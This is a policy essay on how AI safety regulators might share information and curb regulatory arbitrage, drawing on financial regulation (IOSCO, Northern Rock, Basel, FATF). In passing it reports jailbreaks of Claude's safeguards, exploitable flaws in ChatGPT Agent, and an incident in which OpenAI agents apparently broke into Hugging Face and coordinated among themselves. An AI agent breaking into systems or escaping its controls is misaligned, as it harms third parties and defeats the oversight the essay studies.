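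The two institutes did more than they had promised. In late 2024 they published joint evaluations of two models they had tested before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes tested, among other things, whether the models could help with biological research or hacking. In the Claude evaluation, American testers found that publicly known tricks could get past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Such joint work also helps with the expertise gap, because each team can check the other's methods.

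Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let both institutes test their models, so the joint tests don't show that either government can pass a developer's secrets to the other without the developer's consent. An American official who wanted to send confidential findings without that consent would have to consider the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets unless the law authorises it. A non-binding MoU with Britain is unlikely to count as authorisation.

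A wider group of governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its first members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members compare testing methods and try to agree on how to interpret results, but the network cannot require them to share findings.

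American, British and Singaporean testers ran the network's first joint exercise on Llama 3.1, which Meta had published for anyone to download. Later exercises covered other languages and AI agents. Using a published model avoids most confidentiality problems, so it is a sensible way to compare methods. But it gives testers little practice in handling the information that matters most before release, such as an unpublished safety test or a model's attempt to escape its controls.

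Membership in the network did not visibly help Australia in September 2026, when news of the Medicare breach took nine days to reach the country's own safety institute. The other members may not have known about the breach, in which case they could not have alerted the institute.

The EU's AI Office can compel developers to hand over documents, so it has more to share. In November 2024 the Commission and Singapore signed an administrative arrangement to cooperate on AI safety, including joint testing and exchanges of information. The arrangement can organise work between the AI Office and Singapore's safety institute, but the EU AI Act still determines which documents may leave the EU. Singapore's institute is based at a university research centre and does not regulate anyone, so it may not qualify as a "regulatory authority" under the Act.

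### Agreements with developers

Safety institutes also sign agreements with the companies they test. In August 2024 the US institute, now CAISI, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to major new models before and after their public release. It planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on safety. This is the closest thing to a channel for governments to share confidential findings, and it exists because the developers agreed to it.

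Testing under these arrangements has found problems. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that US government testers had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a way of manipulating the agent could have taken control of the computer it was using and impersonated the user on websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Free expert testing gives companies a reason to cooperate.

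A company has less reason to volunteer information that could delay a release or lead to a lawsuit. The American agreements, as announced, concerned major models around the time of their public release. A promise of access before release would not clearly have covered the prototype that took part in the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI never meant to release it. Adding internal models to the next agreement would help, but the company would have to consent to that too.

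Britain signed an MoU with Anthropic in February 2025 and one with OpenAI that July. Both are voluntary and not legally binding. In the OpenAI MoU, the company and Britain's AI Security Institute agreed to develop a programme for sharing technical information. The MoU also covers the use of OpenAI's products in public services and possible investment in British data centres. A government that hopes for investment may hesitate to press the investor for unwelcome facts, or to publish them. Keeping safety testing in a separate agreement would reduce this conflict of interest, though ministers would still know about the investment.

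### What MoUs do about arbitrage

Arbitrage is lawful, which limits what an enforcement MoU can do about it. Under IOSCO's MoU, a regulator must identify the law that someone may have broken before it can ask for help. Cedar, the hypothetical developer that trains a model in a foreign zone and uses it only internally, has broken no AI safety law anywhere. Even if every AI regulator had signed an equivalent agreement, none could make a valid request about Cedar's safety practices.

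An MoU can help when a country's rule still applies to a developer that trains its model abroad, because officials then need evidence from the place where the training happened. But the effect may be too small to change the developer's decision. The hypothetical developer that trained abroad to avoid a six-month delay saved $1.5 billion and faced a one-in-five chance that the rule would still apply. If an MoU doubled that chance by giving officials better access to evidence, the expected cost of going abroad would rise from $560 million to $920 million, and the developer would still go because it would save more than that.

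Firms would have nothing to gain from moving if the host country agreed to apply the same rule. Regulators can write that intention into an MoU, but a host that profits from lighter rules can delay or withdraw. Even Kazakhstan's regulators, who answer to one president, had no harmonised rules to report more than two years after the IMF's advice. Binding rules, or a credible threat to exclude firms from weakly supervised places, did more after the collapse of BCCI.

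A host may cooperate anyway if it gets something in return. IOSCO offers votes and committee seats, and investors seem to reward countries that join. For compute hubs, the reward could be easier access to American chips, but the United States would have to start asking them to cooperate on AI safety as well as on chip controls.

### What MoUs do about missing information

MoUs are much better suited to practical gaps, where an authority is allowed to share a fact but shares it late or not at all. An agreement with a named contact, a standard form and a way to verify the sender might have saved most of the five days that Services Australia took to confirm the flaw in its Medicare portal. It could also have required the recipient to tell the safety institute the same day.

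Memoranda on AI need especially careful wording on unsolicited information. A bank regulator usually knows which banks exist and can ask about them, but an AI regulator may not know that an internal model or a foreign training run exists. A clause that merely permits sharing, like the one in Kazakhstan, leaves the decision to busy officials who may not see why the information matters. A better clause would list events to be reported within a fixed time, such as a model escaping a test environment or breaking into a foreign computer system. It would still not be enforceable, but a missed deadline is easier to notice than a lack of effort.

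An MoU can't make a developer report an incident or permit an official to share information that a statute keeps secret. IOSCO overcame the secrecy problem by requiring members to have the necessary legal powers before joining. If the AI network adopted the same test today, it would probably lose most of its members, since few safety institutes can compel a developer to produce anything. If it also listed members that have promised to seek the missing powers, as IOSCO does, the institutes could stay while their legislatures decide whether to grant those powers.

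## Board seats

Unlike an MoU, a seat on another body's board can help a regulator that doesn't already know what to ask for, because the member gets the papers and hears the discussion without making a request. The value of a seat depends on which papers reach the board, what the member can vote on, and whether the member may share what they learn.

| Kind of seat | Papers the member usually sees | What the member can vote on | Passing information on |
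|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulator on a zone's governing body | Strategy papers or draft rules | Strategy or rules, rarely decisions about one firm | Needs a basis in law or in an agreement |
| Two regulators on each other's boards | The other authority's board papers | Its budget, policies and general rules | Secrecy law still applies |
| Outside party on a company's board | Accounts, plans and major contracts | The company's biggest decisions | Duties to the company normally forbid it |

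An official who learns confidential information while sitting on another organisation's board still needs permission to share it with their own agency, because a board seat is not a legal gateway.

### The council above the Astana centre

The Management Council of Kazakhstan's Astana International Financial Centre (AIFC) appoints and dismisses the chair of the centre's regulator, AFSA, under AIFC's *The Structure of the Bodies of the Astana International Financial Centre* (2016), as amended in 2021. It can also dismiss the rest of AFSA's board and annul acts of the centre's governor.

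The council sets strategy and leaves supervision of firms to AFSA. The document gives council members no right to see AFSA's files on a firm, and it has no rule on whether they may take council papers back to their own agencies. Kazakhstan's president chairs the council, and a central bank governor is unlikely to lead a vote against the president who appointed him.

In 2023 the IMF listed two seats on the Management Council of the Astana International Financial Centre (AIFC) among the steps Kazakhstan had taken to manage the risks of having two financial systems. The central bank governor held one, and the head of the domestic financial regulator held the other. The regulator's head has since lost her seat. AIFC's *The Management Council of the Astana International Financial Centre was renewed* (2024) does not list her among the members who met on 5 September that year, and AIFC's membership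 list still omitted her in July 2026. The regulator whose rules a firm might avoid by moving to the centre therefore no longer has a vote on the centre's strategy.

The new council includes the chairs of AFSA and the centre's stock exchange. AFSA regulates that exchange, so the chairman of a regulated company now sits on the body that can dismiss the regulator's chair. There is no public evidence that he has used his seat to influence AFSA, but it is an obvious conflict of interest.

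### A seat for the centre on the national council

Kazakhstan's Financial Stability Council advises the president on risks to the whole financial system. AFSA was not a member when the IMF examined the arrangement in 2023, although the AIFC's governor had attended a meeting that June to discuss the crypto-asset pilot. The IMF recommended that the centre take part whenever a topic concerned it, and suggested a yearly discussion of the links between the two systems.

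The *Regulation on the Council for financial stability of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2019), issued by the President and amended in January 2024, lists the governor of the Astana International Financial Centre as one of the council's six members. The Astana Financial Services Authority still has no seat.

Members can propose agenda items, and they receive papers that the central bank prepares. The council meets at least once a quarter and decides by simple majority, but its decisions are only recommendations. State bodies then have three months to report whether they have followed a recommendation and, if not, why.

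The AIFC's governor can learn a lot from this seat, because the council can ask the domestic regulator about firms' financial condition and the measures it has taken against them. The council may learn less from the AIFC. It can request material from "other organizations", which could include AFSA, but the regulation names only the central bank and the domestic regulator as sources. The other members may therefore depend on the governor to raise AFSA's concerns.

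The governor attended the council's July 2026 meeting, according to the National Bank of Kazakhstan's *Meeting of the Financial Stability Council of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2026). The council discussed household debt growth and the central bank's yearly financial stability report. The public notice mentions no business concerning the AIFC, though such notices are short.

Another notice, the National Bank of Kazakhstan's *Financial Stability Council Discussed Creation of a Single Coordination Platform*, describes a plan for a new forum where the central bank, the domestic regulator, the finance ministry and the AIFC would coordinate regulation. All four already sat on the council that discussed the plan, which suggests that its quarterly meetings of very senior people were not enough for routine coordination.

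### GIFT City's authority

India gives its domestic regulators a more direct role in GIFT City, a financial zone in the state of Gujarat. The Parliament of India's *The International Financial Services Centres Authority Act, 2019* (2019) created one authority, IFSCA, to develop and regulate financial services in such zones. IFSCA can have up to nine members:

- a chairperson
- one nominee each from the central bank and the regulators of securities, insurance and pensions
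- two finance ministry officials
- two others whom the government appoints on a committee's advice

Section 13 of the Act transfers the four domestic regulators' powers to IFSCA inside the zones. IFSCA (2026) counts 15 national statutes under which it now exercises those powers. A bank in GIFT City therefore has a single Indian regulator for its business there, and the domestic regulators' main formal influence over that business is their vote on IFSCA's board.

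That vote covers the rules themselves. According to IFSCA's *Authority Meetings*, the agenda for 27 June 2024 included draft regulations on payment systems, banking and stock exchange listings. TaxGuru's *IFSCA Approves Market Abuse Rules, Fund Management Reforms & IBC Regulations* (2026) reports that the members approved rules on insider trading and investment funds in July 2026. A domestic regulator can thus see a lighter rule before it takes effect and argue against it. If all nine members vote, the four nominees need one other member to block a rule.

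The Indian government can also give IFSCA binding directions on policy, so a determined minister could override the nominees' objections. Nominees have more influence when the ministry is undecided.

The nominees continue to work for the regulators that sent them. Taxmann's *Govt Nominates Shri Manoj Kumar of SEBI as Member of IFSCA*, for example, identifies one as an executive director of the securities regulator. He would quickly notice if a zone rule undercut one of his own agency's rules. But the Act's provisions on membership and meetings do not authorise him to share IFSCA's confidential papers with colleagues there. They require a member with a direct or indirect interest in a matter to disclose it and withdraw, but do not specify whether loyalty to another regulator counts as an interest.

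The authority held its 29th meeting in July 2026, having met about five times a year since it began work in 2020. That is often enough to review draft rules, but not to share news of an incident promptly.

A country planning an AI zone could copy the Indian design and give its national AI regulator a vote on the zone's rules. If Cedar, the hypothetical developer that uses its model only internally, trained that model in the zone, the regulator could argue for a rule covering internal use. But the regulator would learn about Cedar's model through its board seat only if somebody put the model on the agenda.

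### Northern Rock and the British cross-memberships

In 1997 the British government moved banking supervision from the Bank of England to the body that became the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The Bank remained responsible for the stability of the financial system as a whole, and the Treasury for legislation and public money. A memorandum of understanding that October set out this division. It also gave the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability a seat on the FSA's board, and the FSA's chairman a seat on the Court, the Bank's board of directors. A standing committee of the three authorities met monthly.

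The Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority (FSA) each had a member on the other's board, who saw its board papers and could vote on matters such as its budget and policies. Neither board handled the day-to-day supervision of individual banks. British law makes it a crime to disclose confidential information about a firm except through listed gateways, but those gateways already let the Bank and the FSA share what they needed for their work. The seats gave them earlier notice of each other's plans.

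The arrangement faced its hardest test in 2007. Northern Rock, a Newcastle mortgage lender, relied heavily on financial markets for its funding, and in August those markets stopped lending. Northern Rock told the FSA about its difficulties on 13 August, and the Bank and the Treasury heard the next day. In September, news that the Bank would give it an emergency loan set off the first run on a British bank in more than a century.

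The House of Commons Treasury Committee reported in January 2008 that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty as Northern Rock's regulator, and that the run was a significant failure of the three-authority system. The authorities had not planned properly for the announcement of the loan, and nobody was clearly in charge. The committee wanted a new deputy governor at the Bank to have explicit responsibility for dealing with failing banks.

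The FSA's supervisors had failed to recognise the danger, so the deputy governor could not learn about it from the FSA's board papers. Slow communication therefore does not explain this failure. The Bank had publicly warned about banks' growing dependence on market funding, and the FSA could see how Northern Rock financed itself. But the FSA's internal audit later found that the regulator had given Northern Rock the longest allowed gap between full risk assessments, three years. In June 2007 the FSA let Northern Rock use its own models to calculate how much capital it needed, and Northern Rock announced a higher dividend the next month.

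Britain abolished the Financial Services Authority in 2013 but kept cross-membership. The Prudential Regulation Authority, now part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound. The Financial Conduct Authority regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The head of each has a seat on the other's governing body.

The Financial Services Act 2012 barred the chief executives of the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, who sit on each other's boards, from taking part in the other board's discussions and decisions about a particular firm. The seats therefore help the authorities notice when their policies clash. Their staff share information about individual banks under a legal duty to coordinate and a memorandum of understanding that the Act also required.

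The two authorities must review that MoU every year and report on how well they coordinate. Their reports have generally been positive, but the authorities are assessing themselves. No published study seems to separate the effect of the seats from the effect of the legal duty, which is probably more important.

Most AI regulators are part of larger government bodies and have no board, so they would struggle to copy the British model. They could exchange staff instead, which might be more useful because a seconded specialist sees the host regulator's daily work.

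### Microsoft's seat at G42

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the Abu Dhabi company behind the UAE's AI campus. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and vice chair, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI products on Microsoft's cloud. American officials had worried about G42's links to China, and the company had been removing Chinese equipment from its systems.

Microsoft and G42 also signed what they called a binding agreement, with assurances to the American and UAE governments about security and responsible AI development. Microsoft told Reuters that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. That would spare it from relying on UAE courts, but enforcement would depend partly on Microsoft, which profits from the partnership.

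Smith's seat gives him a vote on G42's major decisions and access to its board papers. He may learn from those papers about a new data centre or a large contract, but a board doesn't normally review the results of each safety test. As a director he also owes G42 loyalty and confidentiality, while Microsoft employs him to advance its interests. He would normally have to recuse himself when G42 negotiates with Microsoft.

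Neither government appointed Smith, and no public document requires him to report to either. If he learned that G42 had let an unapproved customer use its chips, the agreement might oblige Microsoft to act or to tell American officials, but outsiders can't check because the agreement's full text is not public. In July 2024 two senior House Republicans asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42's links to China before the partnership went further.

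Public evidence of compliance since then is mostly indirect. Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that the United States had licensed it to send the equivalent of 60,400 more Nvidia A100 chips to the UAE, on top of 21,500 under earlier licences. It also said it had done substantial work to meet the security conditions. The licences suggest the Commerce Department was satisfied with Microsoft's own safeguards. They are weaker evidence of G42's compliance, and there seems to be no public audit of its promises.

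A company can also let an outsider attend its board as an observer, who can read the papers and ask questions but cannot vote. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board from late 2023 until July 2024, when it gave up the position while competition authorities were examining the two companies' relationship.

Some governments put officials on company boards. Kazakhstan's securities law gives the domestic regulator and the central bank each a permanent voting seat on the board of the national stock exchange, according to the exchange (KASE, 2026). The regulator's representative hears about problems directly, but also helps make decisions that the regulator may later have to judge, which could make it reluctant to criticise them.

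American defence rules offer a better model for keeping a government informed. When a foreign company owns a US contractor that does classified work, the US government can require the contractor to appoint government-approved outside directors. These directors must ensure that the company protects classified information and report violations to the government. The US could make a similar duty for directors at a company like G42 a condition of its chip licences. The host government would have to accept that a director was reporting to Washington.

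### Seats on a body that supervises firms

Seats have more effect when the board makes decisions about individual firms. Since 2014 the European Central Bank has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area. National supervisors vote on its Supervisory Board, which prepares decisions on those banks, and their staff join the teams that examine the banks. Board members must act in the interest of the EU as a whole, so a national supervisor is not supposed to protect its own country's banks.

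European data protection law shows how such a vote can limit arbitrage. The authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads most cases about it, which gives companies a reason to choose a lenient country. But the other national authorities see the lead authority's draft decision and can object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, where each country has a vote, can settle the dispute with a binding decision. Ireland's regulator had proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million, but in 2021, after the board told it to reconsider, it imposed a fine of €225 million.

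The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models for all member states, so a developer can't get a more lenient supervisor by putting its European office in a different country. Member states have seats on the European AI Board, which advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the AI Act consistently. The AI Office runs the Board's secretariat and attends its meetings without a vote.

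The board can give an opinion when the Act's scientific panel warns the Commission that a model may be dangerous. It cannot give orders to developers, and its members do not automatically receive the AI Office's files.

A separate provision helps national authorities obtain facts about a particular model. Suppose French officials are investigating a high-risk recruitment tool but cannot finish without information about the model inside it. Under Article 75 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, they can send the AI Office a reasoned request, which is more useful for that investigation than France's seat on the board. The office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days.

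Central supervision leaves national authorities dependent on the AI Office. If it misjudged a model, the board's members could advise it to reconsider, but they could not overrule it as the data protection authorities overruled Ireland's regulator.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, who come from outside organisations but work inside the company. Anthropic committed to doing this on its own. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment.

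An embedded evaluator has no vote but could see much more than a director. Managers usually decide what matters before directors receive board papers. An evaluator who works with the testing team could read an agent's messages on the day it sends them. Before the Hugging Face attack, a director would probably have heard nothing, but an experienced evaluator might have asked why the agents were writing to each other.

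This advantage depends on the terms of access. An embedded evaluator could face limits like those OpenAI set for METR and Redwood Research after the attack. A developer might also withhold its internal models, or forbid the evaluator from telling a regulator about a problem without the developer's consent. The evaluator could close an information gap between a company and a government only if its contract permitted such warnings. Preferably, the contract would require them within a fixed time.

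American bank supervisors have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision. In his 2009 report, he described examiners who deferred too readily to the banks and a culture that discouraged them from speaking up. Evaluators face similar pressure when their organisation hopes for future access or income from a laboratory. Rotating staff and paying evaluators from a common fund would reduce that pressure.

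On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor who visits periodically is a weaker check than an evaluator who works at the company every day. There is still little public evidence of how the embedded-evaluator pledges work in practice.

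### Where a seat helps

A board seat reduces arbitrage only if the member can influence the rule or decision that makes moving worthwhile. India's domestic regulators have a chance to do this because they vote on GIFT City's rules before those rules take effect. Kazakhstan's domestic regulator no longer votes on the Astana centre's strategy.

Such seats mostly work within one country. A host government that attracts developers with light rules has little reason to give a foreign regulator a vote on those rules, and California has no authority to demand one. The European exception depends on binding law that all the member states accepted.

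A company director is an even weaker safeguard against arbitrage. If moving a training run abroad is lawful and would save the company more than $1 billion, the director's duty to the company will usually favour the move. A government-approved director could have a separate duty to report the plan, but regulators would still need a rule that applied to the training run once it was abroad.

Seats do more for some information gaps than for others.

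| Gap | Effect of a seat |
|---|---|
| Reporting gap | The member may hear facts that no law requires anyone to report, if they reach the board |
| Legal gap | None, unless a law or contract lets the member pass facts on |
| Practical gap | Early notice of plans and a personal contact, but little help between meetings |
| Expertise gap | Depends on the member's knowledge and access to technical staff |

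A board seat might not have helped Australia's AI Safety Institute learn about the Medicare breach any sooner, because a board that meets quarterly could easily have taken longer than nine days.

Board seats are better suited to slower decisions, such as whether a zone should exempt internal use from a national AI law. The national regulator can explain the danger of an exemption while the text is still a draft. It should send someone who understands both the models and the law, because a senior official who understands neither may approve an exemption without noticing it.

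## Whether the lessons of financial regulation hold for AI

Most of the evidence on MoUs and board seats comes from finance. Applying it to AI relies on an argument by analogy:

1. Cooperation between regulators limits arbitrage in finance.
2. Frontier AI resembles finance in the ways that make cooperation work.
3. The same devices will therefore limit arbitrage in AI.

There is some evidence, though modest, that sharing information helps financial regulators. Enforcement and foreign investment rose after regulators joined IOSCO's memorandum, but a college of supervisors missed the fraud at BCCI, and banks kept sending business to places with lighter rules. Even if AI were exactly like finance, then, AI regulators could expect only partial success.

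The claimed resemblance consists of six premises:

- Regulators can locate the activity and assign it to a legal entity.
- They hold comparable facts, which firms must supply by law.
- They share an agreed standard.
- A failure hurts both countries enough to make their regulators candid.
- Exclusion from a market or payment system is a credible threat.
- Events are slow enough for one regulator to ask and another to reply.

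### Finding the activity and the company behind it

A bank needs a licence, which names a company and a supervisor, but in most countries a frontier developer can train a model without one. The developer can also spread the work over several companies. One subsidiary might own the weights, a second rent the chips and a third employ the engineers. Over a fast connection, the developer could copy a two-terabyte model to another country in about half an hour.

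Banking can also be hard to track. A bank can book a trade at a foreign office within a day without anything visibly moving. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had almost 3,000 legal entities when it failed in 2008, and its trading partners struggled to add up what the group owed them. Governments responded with a worldwide system of identity codes for companies that trade in financial markets.

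Large training runs are easier to find than trades because they need data centres that use as much electricity as a town and can't move. There are also fewer companies to watch. A generous count of developers near the frontier might reach 20, while the United States alone has more than 4,000 banks. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests exploring a registry of who owns AI chips, with a unique number for each chip, roughly like the identity codes for companies.

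Regulators can locate training at least as well as they can locate banking. Internal use of a finished model is harder to find, because it needs far fewer chips than a training run and a chip registry would not show what the chips were doing.

### Facts that firms must supply

Bank supervisors collect regular reports in set formats and can punish a bank that refuses to file them. If a British supervisor tells a counterpart in Singapore that a bank's capital ratio is 9 per cent, both know roughly what that means.

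AI regulators can't yet exchange facts as easily as financial regulators can. Most safety institutes can't compel developers to supply information, and what developers do supply is hard to compare. Two companies may each report that its model failed to break into a test network, even though one gave its model better software tools and a hundred more attempts. Regulators could share both reports in full and still not know which model was more dangerous.

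Bank figures also involve judgement, as when Northern Rock used its own models to calculate capital, and they can be false, as BCCI's were. AI developers have an advantage because their systems can store every instruction an agent gives and every reply it receives. A bank inspector rarely has such a complete record of why someone approved a loan. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records, weeks after it happened. Computing use is also easy to compare across countries, since an operation is the same in Texas and Abu Dhabi.

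The information needed for good supervision exists, but regulators in most countries lack the legal power to demand it, and they have no common test for interpreting it. A memorandum of understanding can help them agree on a test, but it can't give them that legal power.

### A standard that both sides accept

The Basel Committee started work in the mid-1970s but did not agree on its first capital standard until 1988. No government wanted to raise requirements for its own banks while foreign competitors kept less capital. In January 1987, American and British regulators published a joint proposal. Japanese and continental European banks needed access to New York and London, and by the end of the year their supervisors had backed a wider version.

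The 1988 Basel accord gave supervisors one number to compare, but it also created a new form of arbitrage. Banks needed no capital against a promise to lend that lasted up to a year, so they sold promises lasting 364 days. A developer that stops training just below a regulatory threshold does much the same. Governments also departed from the agreed text. In 2014 the Basel Committee judged the EU's version of its later rules "materially non-compliant".

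AI has no equivalent of the capital ratio. The compute thresholds in European and American law measure the size of a training run, not how dangerous the resulting model is, and governments haven't agreed on how much danger is acceptable.

The two leading AI powers also disagree about whether to seek a worldwide standard. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while President Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. The two accounts are compatible if Trump accepts national rules but not international ones.

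The Basel accord suggests that two governments could agree on rules before the rest of the world does, if their markets are too important for others to lose. The US and UK did this on bank capital in 1987. California, New York and Illinois have already adopted very similar AI rules without a treaty. But the US government has no frontier safety law of its own on which to base such an agreement.

### A failure that hurts both sides

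Banking supervisors learned to cooperate partly because a bank failure in one country caused losses in others. In June 1974, German authorities closed Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, at the end of the German working day. Banks that had already paid it German marks were still waiting for their dollars in New York. The failure led to the creation of the Basel Committee.

Countries that share losses aren't always candid with each other. When the Icelandic bank Landsbanki collapsed in October 2008 and money was short, Iceland and Britain each looked after their own citizens. Iceland protected deposits at home but not those of about 300,000 British savers with Icesave, the bank's online branch. Britain froze the bank's British assets under an anti-terrorism law.

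Compared with a financial failure, an AI failure may do more of its harm outside the developer's home country. The home country gets the revenue and any military advantage from a powerful model, while a rogue agent might shut down a hospital on another continent. If the home government stays silent, its leading company avoids bad publicity and perhaps a delay to its next model.

One strong reason to disclose an accident is that the victim may mistake it for an attack. If an AI agent from an American laboratory entered a Chinese power company's network, officials in Beijing would have to decide whether American spies had sent it. A quick, truthful explanation would serve both governments.

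A home government has less reason to tell other countries about a danger they are unlikely to notice. If a laboratory discovered that an unreleased model could get around the safeguards of most commercial software, foreign governments would want to know, but nobody outside the company would have seen anything that needed explaining. Home governments therefore have the least reason to volunteer the facts that would be most useful before a disaster.

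### A threat to shut firms out

International banks need access to dollars. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas admitted breaking American sanctions, paid almost $9 billion and lost the right to process some dollar payments for a year. Few banks will risk that penalty to save on compliance.

Advanced chips give the United States similar power over AI developers, because Nvidia's products have fewer good substitutes than most banks' services do. The EU can also withdraw a model from its market.

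Both threats work better on some targets than on others. The threat of losing European customers does not affect Cedar, the hypothetical developer in a foreign zone, because it uses its model only internally. A country cut off from chips may learn to make them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to build its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was "probably many years behind".

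The United States is the hardest country to threaten with exclusion. If the EU barred the leading American models, European companies that rely on them would suffer immediately. Financial regulation has the same weakness, since no country could easily cut off the large American banks.

This matters less for arbitrage than for AI safety in general. A developer looking for lighter rules is likely to consider a small country or special zone that needs foreign chips and customers, and such places can't ignore a threat to cut off their access to either. The premise therefore holds fairly well for compute hubs. But the United States controls most of the chips, and it has used that control to restrain China, not to make hubs adopt safety rules.

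### Time to ask and answer

An IOSCO information request suits an investigation into trades that happened months ago. It would have been too slow to help on 9 March 2023, when customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in a day. Over the following weekend, the Bank of England sold SVB's London subsidiary to HSBC for £1. It could act quickly because the subsidiary was a separate company and British law already let the Bank of England take control of it. Having these arrangements in place mattered more than any information the regulators exchanged that weekend.

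AI incidents can be just as fast. Governments could not have stopped the three-day break-in at Hugging Face by alerting each other, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

Regulatory arbitrage is much slower than an incident. A developer that wants to train abroad has to find a site, sign contracts, obtain chips and run them for weeks or months. A host government may spend a year writing the law for a new zone. Regulators have plenty of time to exchange letters if they know this is happening. The premise that they have time to ask each other for information therefore mostly holds for relocation, but usually not for incidents, where warnings need to go out without a request.

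### Secrecy and rivalry

Bank supervisors keep information confidential mainly to protect depositors and businesses. AI regulators may also hold information that their governments regard as a military advantage, so a spy agency or defence ministry may decide what the regulators can share.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that AI laws often exempt defence and national security. Governments frequently regulate these areas through unpublished documents, so an outsider who finds no rule can't tell whether none exists. This is a serious problem for recognition, because a regulator can't compare its own rules with a foreign rule it isn't allowed to read. A developer could also use the exemptions for arbitrage without moving its operations, by taking on a defence contract and arguing that civilian rules no longer cover the model it is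 training.

Rivalry between countries changes what their officials count as a failure. Bank supervisors in different countries usually want the same thing for a weak bank, which is that it recover or close quietly. But Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official who believes this has good reason to hide weaknesses in American models and welcome them in Chinese ones. A detailed report on how a safeguard failed could also help a rival country attack the model it was meant to protect.

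After the 1991 Gulf War revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began to consider intelligence from member states. It limited access to a few staff, punished leaks and kept the ability to check the intelligence itself. Trager and colleagues cite research that these precautions led states to share more. They think similar precautions would help with AI, but that leading states would still withhold some information that they should share in the public interest.

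The nuclear powers also shared the aim of stopping other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China have no equally strong common aim in AI. Allies are in a better position, and an exchange between Britain and Japan about a failed test may be much more like ordinary banking supervision.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and his co-authors proposed a scheme that relies less on regulators' goodwill. Governments would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards and certify countries that met them. National regulators would keep supervising developers, while the organisation checked each country's laws and its ability to enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

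As an example, the standards could require a country to license:

- models that take more than 10^24 operations to train
- the companies that train them
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips

A data centre would have to refuse unlicensed customers and report those that train frontier models.

Cedar could not escape this scheme as easily as it escapes the AI Act. Training its model took 2 × 10^26 operations, 200 times the suggested threshold, so the host country would have to license and supervise Cedar or risk losing its own certificate. An import ban would hurt the host's other exporters, though not Cedar, which has no customers. A ban on chip sales would hurt Cedar too. Because the scheme penalizes the government that offers lighter rules, that government has much less reason to offer them.

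Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee their airlines and airports, but individual governments decide whether to keep out planes from a country that falls short. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs its own assessments and can bar a country's airlines. Similarly, ports can detain ships from countries that break the rules.

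The other model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and publishes "grey" and "black" lists of countries with weak controls. It cannot fine anyone, but banks become more cautious about listed countries. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. The United Arab Emirates, one of today's main compute hubs, has already changed its rules under this kind of pressure. The FATF put it on the grey list in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after it tightened its controls.

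Trager and his co-authors report that 76 per cent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. They also report that worldwide aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers rose several thousandfold. Neither figure proves that certification works, because better engines and radar also made flying safer and, as Trager and his co-authors acknowledge, trends in money laundering are hard to measure.

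A stronger version of the plan would certify a country only if its own law restricted trade with uncertified ones. International agreements often fail because each member hopes that others will take on the burden of punishing offenders. Here the punishment would be automatic, and a government would have to change its law to avoid imposing it. But if one important market left, others could follow.

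Several objections are harder to answer:

Trager and his co-authors accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Customs officers know which country a plane came from, but they can't tell whether a model from an uncertified country wrote part of an accounting program. Restrictions on chips are more practical.

**Countries have not agreed on a minimum standard for certification.** Trager and his co-authors made their plan conditional on sufficient international consensus. Trump's statement in Shenzhen suggests that his government would not join, and few countries could realistically refuse AI from the United States.

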